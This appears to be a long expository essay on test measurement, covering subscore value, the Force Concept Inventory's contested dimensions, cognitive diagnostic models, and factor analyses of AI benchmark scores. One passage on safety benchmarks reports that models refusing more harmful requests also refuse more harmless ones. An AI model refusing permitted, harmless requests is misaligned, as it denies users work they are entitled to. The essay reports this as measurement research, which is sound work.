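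One failed subscore involves a distinction close to the one physics teachers care about. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, divided a university exam on test theory into 20 items on conceptual understanding and 14 on factual knowledge. The conceptual score had a reliability of 0.58 and the factual score 0.52. The total removed 80% of the error in estimating conceptual understanding, so it was a better estimate than the conceptual score itself. Chance errors weaken any correlation between short tests, which undercuts Meijer and colleagues' reading of the modest 0.54 correlation between the two scores as a sign that they were distinct. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This gives 0.54 / √(0.58 × 0.52) = 0.98, so conceptual understanding and factual knowledge were almost perfectly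 correlated on this exam.

That result is compatible with Mazur's. Meijer and colleagues sorted the items by judgement after the exam, and nobody had written them to separate understanding from knowledge. Mazur chose his pairs of circuit problems so that a student could solve one by following a procedure and fail the other. Sinharay and colleagues warn that no statistical method can extract several abilities from a test that measures only one.

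The criterion uses reliabilities and correlations estimated from a sample of test-takers, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the basic method ignores the uncertainty in those estimates. A subscore that narrowly passes or fails in a small sample could easily get the opposite result in a new one.

### When one test-taker differs from the group

Sinharay and colleagues give a fictional candidate, Mary Poppins, the scores of a real person who took the primary-teaching exam. Her total was 75, not far below the average of 78.6, but she got 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4. Based on her total alone, the best estimate of her true mathematics score is 18.3, slightly below average. The estimate is 13.1 based on her mathematics score and 14.4 based on both, so she very probably is weak in mathematics.

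On this exam, the mathematics subscore passed Haberman's test, with a reliability of 0.85 against 0.76 for the total, but the science subscore failed, with 0.72 against 0.79. If the exam board had reported only the subscores that passed, someone with Mary's problem in science would not have learned of it.

This can happen because Haberman's criterion compares average errors over a whole group, and a few unusual members hardly affect the group's reliabilities and correlations. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI models, the true totals have a standard deviation of 15 points. For 990 of the models, true accuracy in algebra equals the true total. The other ten are 40 points worse in algebra, but algebra is too small a part of the test to change their totals much. The correlation between true algebra score and true total is still 0.97. If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.95 as before, the algebra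 score adds no value.

Yet the algebra score would reveal the gap in nearly all of the ten models. Chance differences between a model's algebra score and its total would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a 40-point shortfall would stand out. A developer who investigated every shortfall of more than 30 points would find about nine of the ten models and probably no others. For the remaining 990, the algebra score is only a noisier version of the total, and those models largely determine the average.

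Paquin and Jain found a milder version of this pattern on MMLU. They estimated each model's ability in STEM and in the other subjects. For 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, so the total describes these models well. It describes the rest badly. The main exceptions were models tuned for reasoning, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which was 0.88 standard deviations higher in STEM.

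Smaller gaps are much harder to find. If the ten hypothetical models were only 15 points worse in algebra, a test for a shortfall at the 5% significance level would flag five or six of them and about 50 of the 990 models that have no gap, so nine out of ten flagged models would be false positives.

The same difficulty arises in tests of people. In *Conditional Subscore Reporting Using Iterated Discrete Convolutions*, Feinberg and von Davier (2020) proposed evaluating subscores for each person instead of for the group, flagging a subscore when it is unexpectedly high or low for someone of that overall ability. But in *A Note on the Use of Categorical Subscores*, Gorney and Sinharay checked these labels against true scores and across parallel versions of a test, and found that they were often inaccurate or inconsistent.

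Rios (2016), in *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores*, measured how many unusual people a group can contain before Haberman's criterion detects them. In simulations with 10,000 test-takers, up to 30% had clearly separate abilities in the different parts of the test, and the rest had a single general ability. Even when the subscores would have added value for that minority on its own, they added value for the whole group in at most 3% of the simulations.

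Rios then looked for such a minority among 8,803 people who had taken a real exam on which no subscore added value. A statistical measure of unusual subscore combinations picked out 579 of them (6.6%), and within this group all four subscores passed the test for added value. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In simulations where everyone had a single ability, the same measure still picked out 5% of people, which here would be about 440. The method also selects people because their subscores differ, so we should expect those subscores to look distinct. In the simulations, the subscores of the selected groups nearly always passed, even when those of the people with truly separate abilities did not. Some of the 579 probably had real weaknesses, but identifying those people would have required a second test.

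## Statistical tests of the Force Concept Inventory's own categories

Most classroom results with the Force Concept Inventory are total scores. The inventory also divides Newtonian force into six dimensions, but the published lists of questions for these dimensions overlap a lot, and researchers who looked for the dimensions in students' answers mostly did not find them. Scores on each dimension may therefore not show which concepts a student is missing.

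### Overlaps between the six dimensions

The table gives the classification that Hestenes and colleagues published, with the 1992 question numbers. The last column, added here, shows which questions appear under only one dimension.

| Dimension | Questions | Questions under no other dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics (describing motion) | 7, 20, 21, 23, 24, 25 | 20, 21 |
| First law | 4, 6, 8, 10, 18, 26, 27, 28 | 4, 8, 10, 26, 27 |
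| Second law | 6, 7, 24, 25 | none |
| Third law | 2, 11, 13, 14 | 2, 11, 13, 14 |
| Superposition (adding forces) | 9, 18, 19, 28 | 19 |
| Kinds of force | 1, 3, 5, 9, 12, 15, 16, 17, 18, 22, 23, 29 | 1, 3, 5, 12, 15, 16, 17, 22, 29 |

No question on the Force Concept Inventory tests only Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration. Question 25, for example, requires a student to know both that a constant force produces a constant acceleration (the second law) and that a constant acceleration means a changing speed (kinematics). A wrong answer doesn't show which of the two the student is missing.

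Question 19 is the only question that tests superposition alone, and Hestenes and colleagues wrote that it failed. In the regular Arizona classes, 65% of students got it right before the course and 74% after. A student who believes that the stronger force alone determines the motion would choose the same answer as one who adds the forces correctly.

The third law is much better separated from the other categories, with four questions that belong only to it. The nine questions that belong only to "kinds of force" cover gravity, friction, air resistance and contact with solid surfaces, so after a low score a teacher would still have to find out which of these the student misunderstands.

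The table of misconceptions has similar overlaps. It lists 28 misconceptions, by the authors' count, in six groups that roughly match the six dimensions. Question 5 asks about the forces on a ball that a boy throws straight up. In option B, an upward force fades as the ball rises, and then a downward force of gravity grows as the ball falls. Hestenes and colleagues list this option under three misconceptions: that a thrown object carries a force that wears off, that gravity gets stronger as things fall, and that gravity acts only after the original push has worn off. Some misconceptions have only one option. Hestenes and colleagues designed no question for the belief in centrifugal force, and wrote that only an interview or a student's own explanation could confirm it.

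### The dispute of 1995

If the six dimensions were separate pieces of knowledge, students who got one first-law question right would tend to get the other first-law questions right too, and factor analysis would sort the questions into six groups. Huffman and Heller (1995) ran this analysis in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?* They found two factors, which they named "Newton's 3rd law" and "Kinds of Forces", in the answers of 145 high-school students, and only "Kinds of Forces" in the answers of 750 university students. They concluded that the questions were only loosely related, and that nobody should break the Inventory down into the six dimensions.

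Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the dimensions describe Newtonian physics and were never meant to describe how students think. Beginners' ideas are vague and often contradict each other, so there is no reason to expect their right answers to fall into a physicist's categories. Huffman and Heller had also scored each answer only as right or wrong, which discarded the information about which wrong options students chose.

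The reply was weaker where Hestenes and Halloun guaranteed that a group of physics professors would show nearly perfect correlations between all the questions. If every professor answers every question correctly, the scores don't vary, so the correlations can't be calculated.

Hestenes and Halloun later made this point themselves. Heller and Huffman had answered them with data from 103 university students who scored above 85%. Only 22 of 300 correlations between pairs of questions exceeded 0.19, which Heller and Huffman took to mean that even high scorers lacked a coherent concept of force. In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes showed that such correlations mean little when nearly everyone is right. Suppose 499 out of 500 people get two questions right and one person misses both. The correlation is then 1. If instead one person misses the first question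 and another misses the second, there are still two mistakes, but the correlation is −0.002.

This is a good answer to the evidence about high scorers, but it doesn't apply to the 750 university students unless nearly all of them scored very high. Halloun and Hestenes agreed that most students do not develop a coherent concept of force in an introductory course.

The two sides disagreed less about how to use the test than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hestenes and Halloun, who helped develop the Inventory, advised teachers to interpret it as a whole rather than by category, because separate pieces of it are "much less reliable and informative". PhysPort nevertheless offers teachers a tool that breaks down the results by cluster of questions.

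### Larger samples and more factors

Later researchers had more students and better statistics. Scott, Schumayer and Gray (2012), in *Exploratory factor analysis of a Force Concept Inventory data set*, analysed data from 2,109 students, and Semak and colleagues (2017) analysed data from 427. The largest of these studies, *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues, 2018), uses a form of item response theory that gives each student several abilities instead of one, so a question can depend on some abilities more than others.

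| Study | Students | Best number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Huffman and Heller | 145 in high school | 2 |
| Huffman and Heller | 750 at university | 1 |
| Scott and colleagues | 2,109 | 5 |
| Semak and colleagues | 427 | 5 before the course, 6 after |
| Stewart and colleagues | 4,716 | 9 |

Much of this disagreement comes from the rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. Stewart and colleagues tried several on the same 4,716 sets of answers. Huffman and Heller's rule, which keeps a factor only if it explains at least another 5 to 10% of the variance, would have kept two. A rule that stops when extra factors explain little more of the variance suggested three or four. A comparison with random data suggested six, and a test of whether one more factor significantly improved the fit suggested nine.

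The studies agree more about what the factors look like. One factor usually accounts for much of the variance, and the smaller ones do not match the six dimensions. Stewart and colleagues traced some of the smaller factors to the test's layout. In the 1995 version they used, several groups of questions each share a description of a situation, so a student who misreads the description may get the whole group wrong. The test also has three pairs of questions that, probably by accident, need almost the same reasoning, and each pair tended to form a factor.

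When Stewart and colleagues removed the repetition, 18 questions and six factors remained. There were as many factors as original dimensions, but the questions were grouped differently. One factor combined three third-law questions with two unrelated to it. Another paired a question about a lift with one about two blocks moving at different speeds.

They had more success when they started from physics. They wrote out expert solutions, listed the principles that each question requires, and modelled each student as having a general ability in mechanics plus a separate ability for each principle. This model fitted the answers better than the 1992 classification did. It also suggested that students' skill with the first law differs from their skill with the second, and that adding forces is partly a separate skill. But for five of the 20 questions analysed, the separate abilities added almost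 nothing to the general one. Only the third law had several questions that required no other principle, and those questions did measure something beyond general ability. All the students had taken the same course at one university. *Confirmatory factor analysis applied to the force concept inventory* (2018), another study of these models, notes that nobody had yet confirmed the proposed factors on independent data.

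A different mechanics test, Thornton and Sokoloff's Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, produced clearer groups. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) reports that a five-factor model closely matched the test's groups of conceptually similar questions. The test has many similar questions in a row, which should make its category scores more reliable. But several questions also share a scenario, so some of the grouping may come from layout, as it did in the Inventory.

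### Unreliable answers and a reliable total

The Inventory's total score is very stable, although students often change their answers. In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave the test twice within a week to 100 students at a college in Montreal. The students were starting a course on electricity and magnetism, had no mechanics lessons between the tests and did not know there would be a second one. They changed 31% of their answers, or about nine out of 30 each, but the average score rose only from 46.9% to 48.5%, and the correlation between students' two totals was 0.89.

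Part of the explanation is that many changed answers don't affect the score. Of all the answers, 13% went from one wrong option to another, 10% from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong. The last two nearly cancel out. An average student had about 14 right answers, lost 18% of them (2.5) and gained 19% of the other 16 (3), for a net gain of half a question.

The class average stays steady because gains and losses cancel, but the correlation is high only if individual students also keep roughly the same rank. If each answer changed independently at these rates, a student's total would typically move by about two questions, or 7 percentage points. Lasry and colleagues observed changes with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With a correlation of 0.89, this implies that the students' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so changes of 8 or 9 points don't reorder the class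 very much.

By the same arithmetic, the score on a category of four questions is much less stable. If a student gets two of the four right, and these answers change as often as the others, the student would get a different category score on a second attempt 47% of the time. Third-law answers may be steadier, because students who hold the dominance principle tend to apply it repeatedly. But a teacher who sees a score fall from two to one has little reason to think that the student has forgotten anything.

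This also helps to reconcile the two sides of the 1995 dispute. For a test of n questions with an average correlation of c between them, a standard estimate of reliability is

reliability = nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If c is only 0.2, the questions are loosely related, as Huffman and Heller said. A test of 30 such questions still has a reliability of 6 / 6.8 = 0.88, close to what Lasry and colleagues measured, but a category of four has a reliability of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. A four-question category score would have little chance of adding anything to the total by Haberman's criterion.

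Without claiming to know what the total measures, Lasry and colleagues took its high reliability as support for the view that it measures a single thing. This doesn't quite follow, because the formula also gives a high reliability for a test of several related abilities if students who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

### Q-matrices and cognitive diagnostic models

Questions that require several concepts are a problem for category scores, but a cognitive diagnostic model is designed to use them. It starts from a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill. Each entry is 1 if the question requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. A second-law question that also requires kinematics gets a 1 in both columns.

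Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, explain the common version known as DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a student either has or lacks each skill. The "and" means that a student needs every skill marked 1 in the question's row. The noise comes from two numbers for each question: the slip rate s, which is the chance that someone with all the skills gets it wrong, and the guess rate g, which is the chance that someone who lacks at least one gets it right. So the probability of a right answer is

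- 1 − s for a student who has every required skill
- g for a student who lacks one or more of them

To diagnose a student, the model works backwards from the answers. Suppose one question requires only the second law, and another requires both the second law and the ability to add forces. Both have a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. A student gets the first question right and the second wrong. The probability of this result is

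- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a student who has only the second law
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a student who has both skills
- 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a student who can only add forces
- 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a student who has neither skill

If the four kinds of student are equally common, dividing each number by their sum, 1.13, gives the probability that this student is of that kind. There is a 72% probability that the student knows the second law, but only a 22% probability that the student can add forces. In a real analysis, researchers also don't know the slip rates, the guess rates or the frequency of each kind of student, so they estimate them from all the students' answers together.

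The diagnosis depends on how accurate the Q-matrix is. If the second question was hard because of a confusing diagram, the diagnosis would still be that the student can't add forces, because the Q-matrix has no column for reading diagrams. Experts usually write the first version and then adjust it where it fits the answers badly, but a good fit doesn't prove that each column measures the skill it is named after.

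*Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) introduced the first Q-matrix for the mechanics inventories, which sorted the questions of three tests by whether they required vectors, conceptual relationships, algebra or visualisations. Some of the same researchers later found these skills too broad. In *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), Le, Nissen and colleagues point out that "visualisations" covered both reading graphs of motion and interpreting force diagrams, so a low score left a teacher unsure which to teach.

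Le and colleagues replaced the four skills with 14 learning objectives from textbooks and exam standards, and tested them on 24,394 end-of-course answer sets from 79 institutions. The model fitted the Inventory well, and for most objectives its accuracy in classifying students' mastery met the standard for low-stakes classroom use. This is the best evidence so far that the existing questions can support a fairly detailed diagnosis, but the accuracy figures come from the model's own probabilities, and nobody interviewed the students to check what they understood. Le and colleagues also plan to test two objectives a week with about 12 questions. If divided evenly, that would be about six per objective, more than the original Inventory has for the third law.

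A Q-matrix that works for one group may not work for another. Naylor and colleagues compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in Johannesburg, using three of the four broad skills. On 14 of the 30 questions, they found large differences between the groups even after allowing for which skills each student had. They attribute this to real differences in how the students reason about forces. If so, students who match on all three skills still differ in ways that affect their answers to nearly half the questions, and three skills are too few to describe what they know.

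Mehrabi and Morphew, in *Uncovering the Cognitive Roots of Misconceptions in Physics Education for Engineering Students*, put misconceptions rather than skills in the columns. They analysed 1,529 engineering students who took the Inventory before and after a course. Their model uses "or" where DINA uses "and", so a student who holds any one of the misconceptions marked for a question will probably get it wrong. The model covers four misconceptions, about force and motion, vector addition, friction, and acceleration and velocity.

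The model's average confidence in its most likely account of how a student had changed was 94% for acceleration and velocity, but 54% for vector addition. Mehrabi and Morphew report that students often acquired misconceptions about vector addition but did not hold them firmly. However, a model that often misclassifies students will also show them changing when they haven't.

Their analysis also used only whether each answer was right or wrong. It therefore could not distinguish someone who thinks the truck pushes harder from someone who thinks the car does, although the Inventory has a separate option for each belief.

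### Categories, distractors and the choice of concepts

The six dimensions probably contributed little to what the Inventory revealed in classrooms. Mazur's shock at his students' results and Hake's comparison of 62 courses were both based on total scores. The main exception is Newton's third law, which has its own questions and recognisable misconceptions and is the only dimension that repeatedly appears in students' answers. Hestenes used a single question to identify which graduate students misunderstood it, then confirmed this in interviews.

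The evidence for the distractors' value is stronger. In their 1995 reply, Hestenes and Halloun credited them with reducing the number of lucky right answers, and the results support this. Before the course, 8% of students in the regular Arizona classes correctly answered the question about a car speeding up while pushing a truck, well below what random guessing would have given. In Wang and Bao's analysis of 2,802 college students, cited by Stewart and colleagues, a very weak student's estimated chance of answering correctly was below the 20% guessing rate on most questions. Without good distractors, more students who lacked a concept would have picked the right answer by elimination or luck, inflating the total scores.

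The choice of questions, more than the distractors, seems to have exposed the gap. Mazur's problem about three light bulbs had no list of tempting explanations to choose from, yet some students who could solve a much harder circuit still got it wrong. Like the Inventory's questions, it was simple and tested a basic idea, and students could not answer it by following a memorised procedure. Hestenes and colleagues suggested that exams contain few such questions because teachers learn to avoid problems that too many students get wrong, which often include simple qualitative ones. The Inventory's distractors made guessing a less plausible explanation for the result and showed which mistaken idea lay behind it.

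The Inventory has no questions on energy or momentum, so a student could get full marks without understanding either. In *Analysis of the most common concept inventories in physics*, Laverty and Caballero (2018) checked what else its questions could show about a student. Questions worth 73% of the points could show that a student understands a core idea of physics. Questions worth 17% could show that a student can use a concept that runs through all the sciences, such as scale and proportion, and questions worth only 7% could show that a student can do something scientists do, such as build a model or argue from evidence. The Inventory was not designed to meet the standard they used, which came two decades later. But a physics department that judged its teaching by this test alone would not find out whether its students could design an experiment.

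## Statistical studies of many models at once

Researchers have analysed AI models in much the same way as the students who took the Force Concept Inventory, with each model treated as a student. They collect many models' scores on many tests and use factor analysis to test whether one ability or several best account for the correlations between the tests. They usually choose the smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations well.

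Most of these studies have found a strong general factor, which limits how much information category scores can add to the total score. The factor's strength depends on which tests and models the researchers included.

### Early studies with three factors and with one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests for language models. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance: reading comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). An average over all the tasks would partly hide this trade-off.

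The sample was too small to establish that there are three abilities. The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models, and the reasoning factor depends mostly on two models. These were successive versions of the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. They scored 3.1 and 3.6 on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1, while no other model scored much above 1. Together, the two account for about 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The factor also includes a test of social bias and a test of common falsehoods, so it may partly reflect how OpenAI trained those two versions.

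*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, nine of them assembled from MMLU subjects. The tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, which combined factual knowledge with reading.

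Ilić and Gignac's choice of tests and items probably strengthened the general factor. They pointed out that none of their 12 tests measured spatial ability. None measured next-word prediction either, which formed a separate factor in Burnell and colleagues' analysis. Before their own analysis, Ilić and Gignac also dropped items that did not correlate positively with the other items in the same test. Test builders normally do this because such items are often faulty, but it can also remove items that test something different.

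### Six possible structures for 4,000 models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It analysed 4,287 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU), graduate-level science (GPQA), mathematics (the hardest level of the MATH benchmark), following instructions (IFEval), multi-step reasoning (MuSR) and a mixture of difficult tasks (BBH). The data included each model's answers to about 20,700 individual items.

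The researchers wrote down six possible factor structures and tested how well each one accounted for the answers, instead of letting software search for factors. There were too many items to analyse at once, so they repeated the test on many random subsets.

| Structure | Assumption | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent abilities | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others | 0.09 | 0.95 |
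| One general ability | A single ability accounts for everything the items have in common | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability shapes six benchmark abilities, which determine the answers | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated abilities | Six benchmark abilities correlate in any pattern | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General plus specific | Each answer depends on a general ability and a separate, unrelated benchmark ability | 0.05 | 0.95 |
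| General plus correlated specific | As above, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit measures how much the correlations implied by a structure differ from the real ones, so lower is better. Prediction is measured on answers that the researchers held back. It is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

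The structure with independent abilities predicted the held-back answers as well as any other, but it fit the data worst. A model's mathematics score does help predict its science score, which would not happen if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. The most flexible structure fit the data best but predicted new answers poorly, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns. Hardy and colleagues preferred a general ability plus specific ones, which did well on both measures. The hierarchy, which also includes a general ability, did almost as well, so the evidence for a general ability is much stronger than the evidence for this particular arrangement. Hardy and colleagues also noted that this kind of analysis tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether it does so with AI models.

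Once the general ability was taken out, the reliability of the specific abilities was 0.68 for following instructions and 0.62 for mathematics, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. These figures come from samples of items, and the full benchmarks would be more reliable. Even so, most of the difference between models' GPQA scores seems to come from general ability and chance, and little from ability specific to graduate-level science.

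Instruction-following looks much more like a separate ability. Larger models had much more general ability, but size made almost no difference to the ability specific to following instructions. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat had far more of that specific ability and slightly less general ability. Two models with equal general ability can therefore differ a lot in how well they follow instructions, so a category score for instruction-following would be useful.

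The benchmark labels were a less reliable guide to the rest of the structure. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned the items among the six benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some pairs of items also remained correlated in ways that none of the six structures explained.

Despite a strong general factor, the leaderboard's average was not a good way to identify the very best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability instead, only one of the about 43 models in the top 1% by average score remained in the top 1%. About 90% of those models stayed in the top 10%.

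### STEM and non-STEM ability on MMLU

Paquin and Jain tested a single division, between MMLU's STEM subjects and all the others. They found a correlation of 0.965 between ability in STEM subjects and ability in the others. A separate calculation, which used equal numbers of items from each side and corrected for chance errors, gave 0.977. Both figures are reliably below 1, so the two abilities are not quite the same.

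The difference between them is small, however. Paquin and Jain hid 5% of the answers and checked whether two abilities predicted them better than one. Two did, and the improvement was far too consistent to be chance. But across the 703,696 hidden answers, it raised the probability given to the actual answer by only about 0.035% on average, for example from 80% to 80.03%.

In their data, 11 of the 50 models with the highest MMLU totals (22%) are not among the 50 best in STEM, so someone who chose 50 models for scientific work by total score would miss 11 of the 50 best in STEM. Only four of the 50 with the highest totals are not among the 50 best in the other subjects.

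Some displacement would happen even if STEM ability and general ability were identical, because STEM has less than a quarter of the items and so gives a noisier ranking than the total. Paquin and Jain drew random sets of items of the same size from the whole benchmark, and these displaced 14.4% of the top 50 on average, or about seven models. STEM displaced about four more, which could be due to chance, since about 9% of the random sets displaced at least as many models as STEM did.

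They also drew random groups of 19 whole subjects, the number that STEM contains. These displaced 22.4%, slightly more than STEM did. Items from the same subject do seem to share something that a random mixture of items lacks, but dividing subjects into STEM and everything else is no more important than dividing them arbitrarily.

Paquin and Jain accept this in the body of the paper. They attribute most of the displacement to the smaller STEM sample and do not treat the 22% as independent evidence for separate abilities. The abstract, however, omits both controls and presents the 22% as a practical consequence of combining "fundamentally separable constructs" in one score. It also states that MMLU mainly measures factual recall rather than reasoning.

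The evidence for that last claim comes mostly from the questions' wording. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question, such as sentence structure and the density of names, and found that they predicted difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects. But together the features accounted for only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty across the benchmark. Under the strictest test, only the density of names clearly had a different effect in STEM. These results are much too weak to show that a model can do well on MMLU by recalling facts while lacking the ability to reason.

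### Safety benchmarks and "Claudiness"

Safety tests give different results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete enough data. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variance, while three accounted for 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

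A total score can be especially misleading for refusal strictness. Three of the benchmarks in this category reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while a fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards it for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with scores on two of the refusal tests (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If one model scores 90% on harmful requests and 40% on harmless ones, and another scores 65% on both, their averages are identical, although the first refuses most of the harmless requests.

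The other two factors are less secure because each rests on only two benchmarks. Contextual harm is defined by AdvBench, which contains openly harmful requests, and Health-ORSC. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases, so their correlation of 0.58 may partly reflect the scoring method. A different rule for choosing the number of factors kept two instead of three. The factors also matched the benchmarks' own descriptions poorly. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they were spread across all three factors.

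For general benchmarks, the evidence of a second dimension is weaker. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half the variance in the underlying scores. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

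In Epoch AI's collection, models rank only slightly more similarly on benchmarks in the same category than on benchmarks in different ones. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them.

Epoch AI points out two possible explanations for the main component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want all of them. Both explanations would produce much the same correlations. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. If the second explanation is right, every model could lack a skill that no developer has worked on, however strong the main component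 is.

### Old data and near-duplicate models

Part of the general factor comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 30% on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 80%. Within each half, scores on the two tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Across the whole sample, the correlation is still 0.86.

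Comparing only models from the same period would avoid this but leave few models to compare. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the main component on four benchmarks accounts for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length, it accounts for 64%. The drop might mean that abilities have started to diverge, but four models are far too few to tell. With only four models, the main component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Newer models also score close to 100% on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to analyse.

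The large leaderboard studies include more models, but many of those models are nearly the same. Anyone can adjust an open model slightly, or merge two, and submit the result. If fifty near-copies of one model are all weak in chemistry, they will look like fifty separate pieces of evidence that chemistry is a distinct ability. Of the 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's study, 869 are distinct, and these come from only 50 combinations of model family and size. When Paquin and Jain removed the duplicates, the share of the top 50 displaced in STEM rose from 22% to 28.8%.

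Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed most of them as too similar to others, largely by comparing their names and sizes. They got similar results with samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so duplicates probably did not create the general factor they found. But a filter based on names can't catch every copy. Hardy and colleagues found that about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores was associated with who had submitted the model, compared with 4% for its architecture. They adjusted for this in their later analyses, but not when comparing the six structures.

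Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and the missing scores cause another problem. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, an informal analysis of Epoch AI's data, first replaced missing scores with average scores. The benchmarks then grouped by release date, since benchmarks of the same age tend to have scores for the same models. Epoch AI instead estimated missing scores from the most similar models, which is more sensible but may make the models look more alike than they are.

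Both large 2026 studies cover models that are now well behind the best. Hardy and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and the models in them averaged only 34% on MMLU-Pro and 12% on the mathematics benchmark. Many of the models in Paquin and Jain's study are from 2024 families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. Neither study includes the leading companies' closed models. The factors might be different for current models, but researchers can no longer use MMLU to find out, because the leading models' scores on it are now too close together.

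### Gaps that all models share

The most serious problem with using these studies to look for gaps would remain even with newer data. In the invented table below, four models answer five questions, and 1 means a right answer.

| Model | Algebra | Chemistry | Law | History | Newton's third law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
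| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algebra, chemistry and law questions all correlate positively with one another, and a single component accounts for two-thirds of their variance. This component is about as strong as the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. The history and third-law questions don't affect this result. All four models score the same on them, so there is no correlation to calculate, and a researcher would drop both before starting.

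None of the four models, including Model A with its top score of 80%, can answer the question on the third law. A general factor accounts for most of the differences between the models. But factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers, so the result would have been the same if all four models had answered that question correctly, and the method can't distinguish a concept that every model has mastered from one that every model lacks.

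A shared gap can also go unnoticed when scores vary. As with the students' exam and concept scores, a correlation is unaffected by any difference that is the same for everyone. In item response theory, a shortfall that all models share raises the estimated difficulty of the questions. In a multiple-choice test, models that lack the concept will get some questions right by guessing, but those right answers won't correlate with their results on other questions. A researcher who removes questions that don't correlate with the rest may therefore remove the evidence of the gap.

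*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, starts with 29 models' answers to 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions written by subject experts. The paper removes 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong, because the results on them showed no variation. From the remaining 428, it concludes that the benchmark measures one general reasoning ability and that its eight subject labels may be arbitrary.

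The 85 questions may be very hard, or some may have errors in their answer keys. They may also test concepts that none of the models had learned, but the analysis could not determine this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise removed safety questions on which all models behaved alike, because such questions do not show how the models differ. However, a dangerous request that every model answers would be among the most important items in a safety test.

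Sharma and colleagues also had less evidence for a single ability than their main result suggests. They calculated that one factor accounted for 99.8% of what the items had in common. But the formula's inputs came from a statistical model that assumed a single ability, and with 428 items the formula gives a result close to 100% almost regardless of the data. Even if every item correlated at only 0.3 with the general factor, the result would be 97.7%. Models' estimated abilities in the four largest subjects correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with their overall ability, which is better evidence, although the overall estimate included those subjects.

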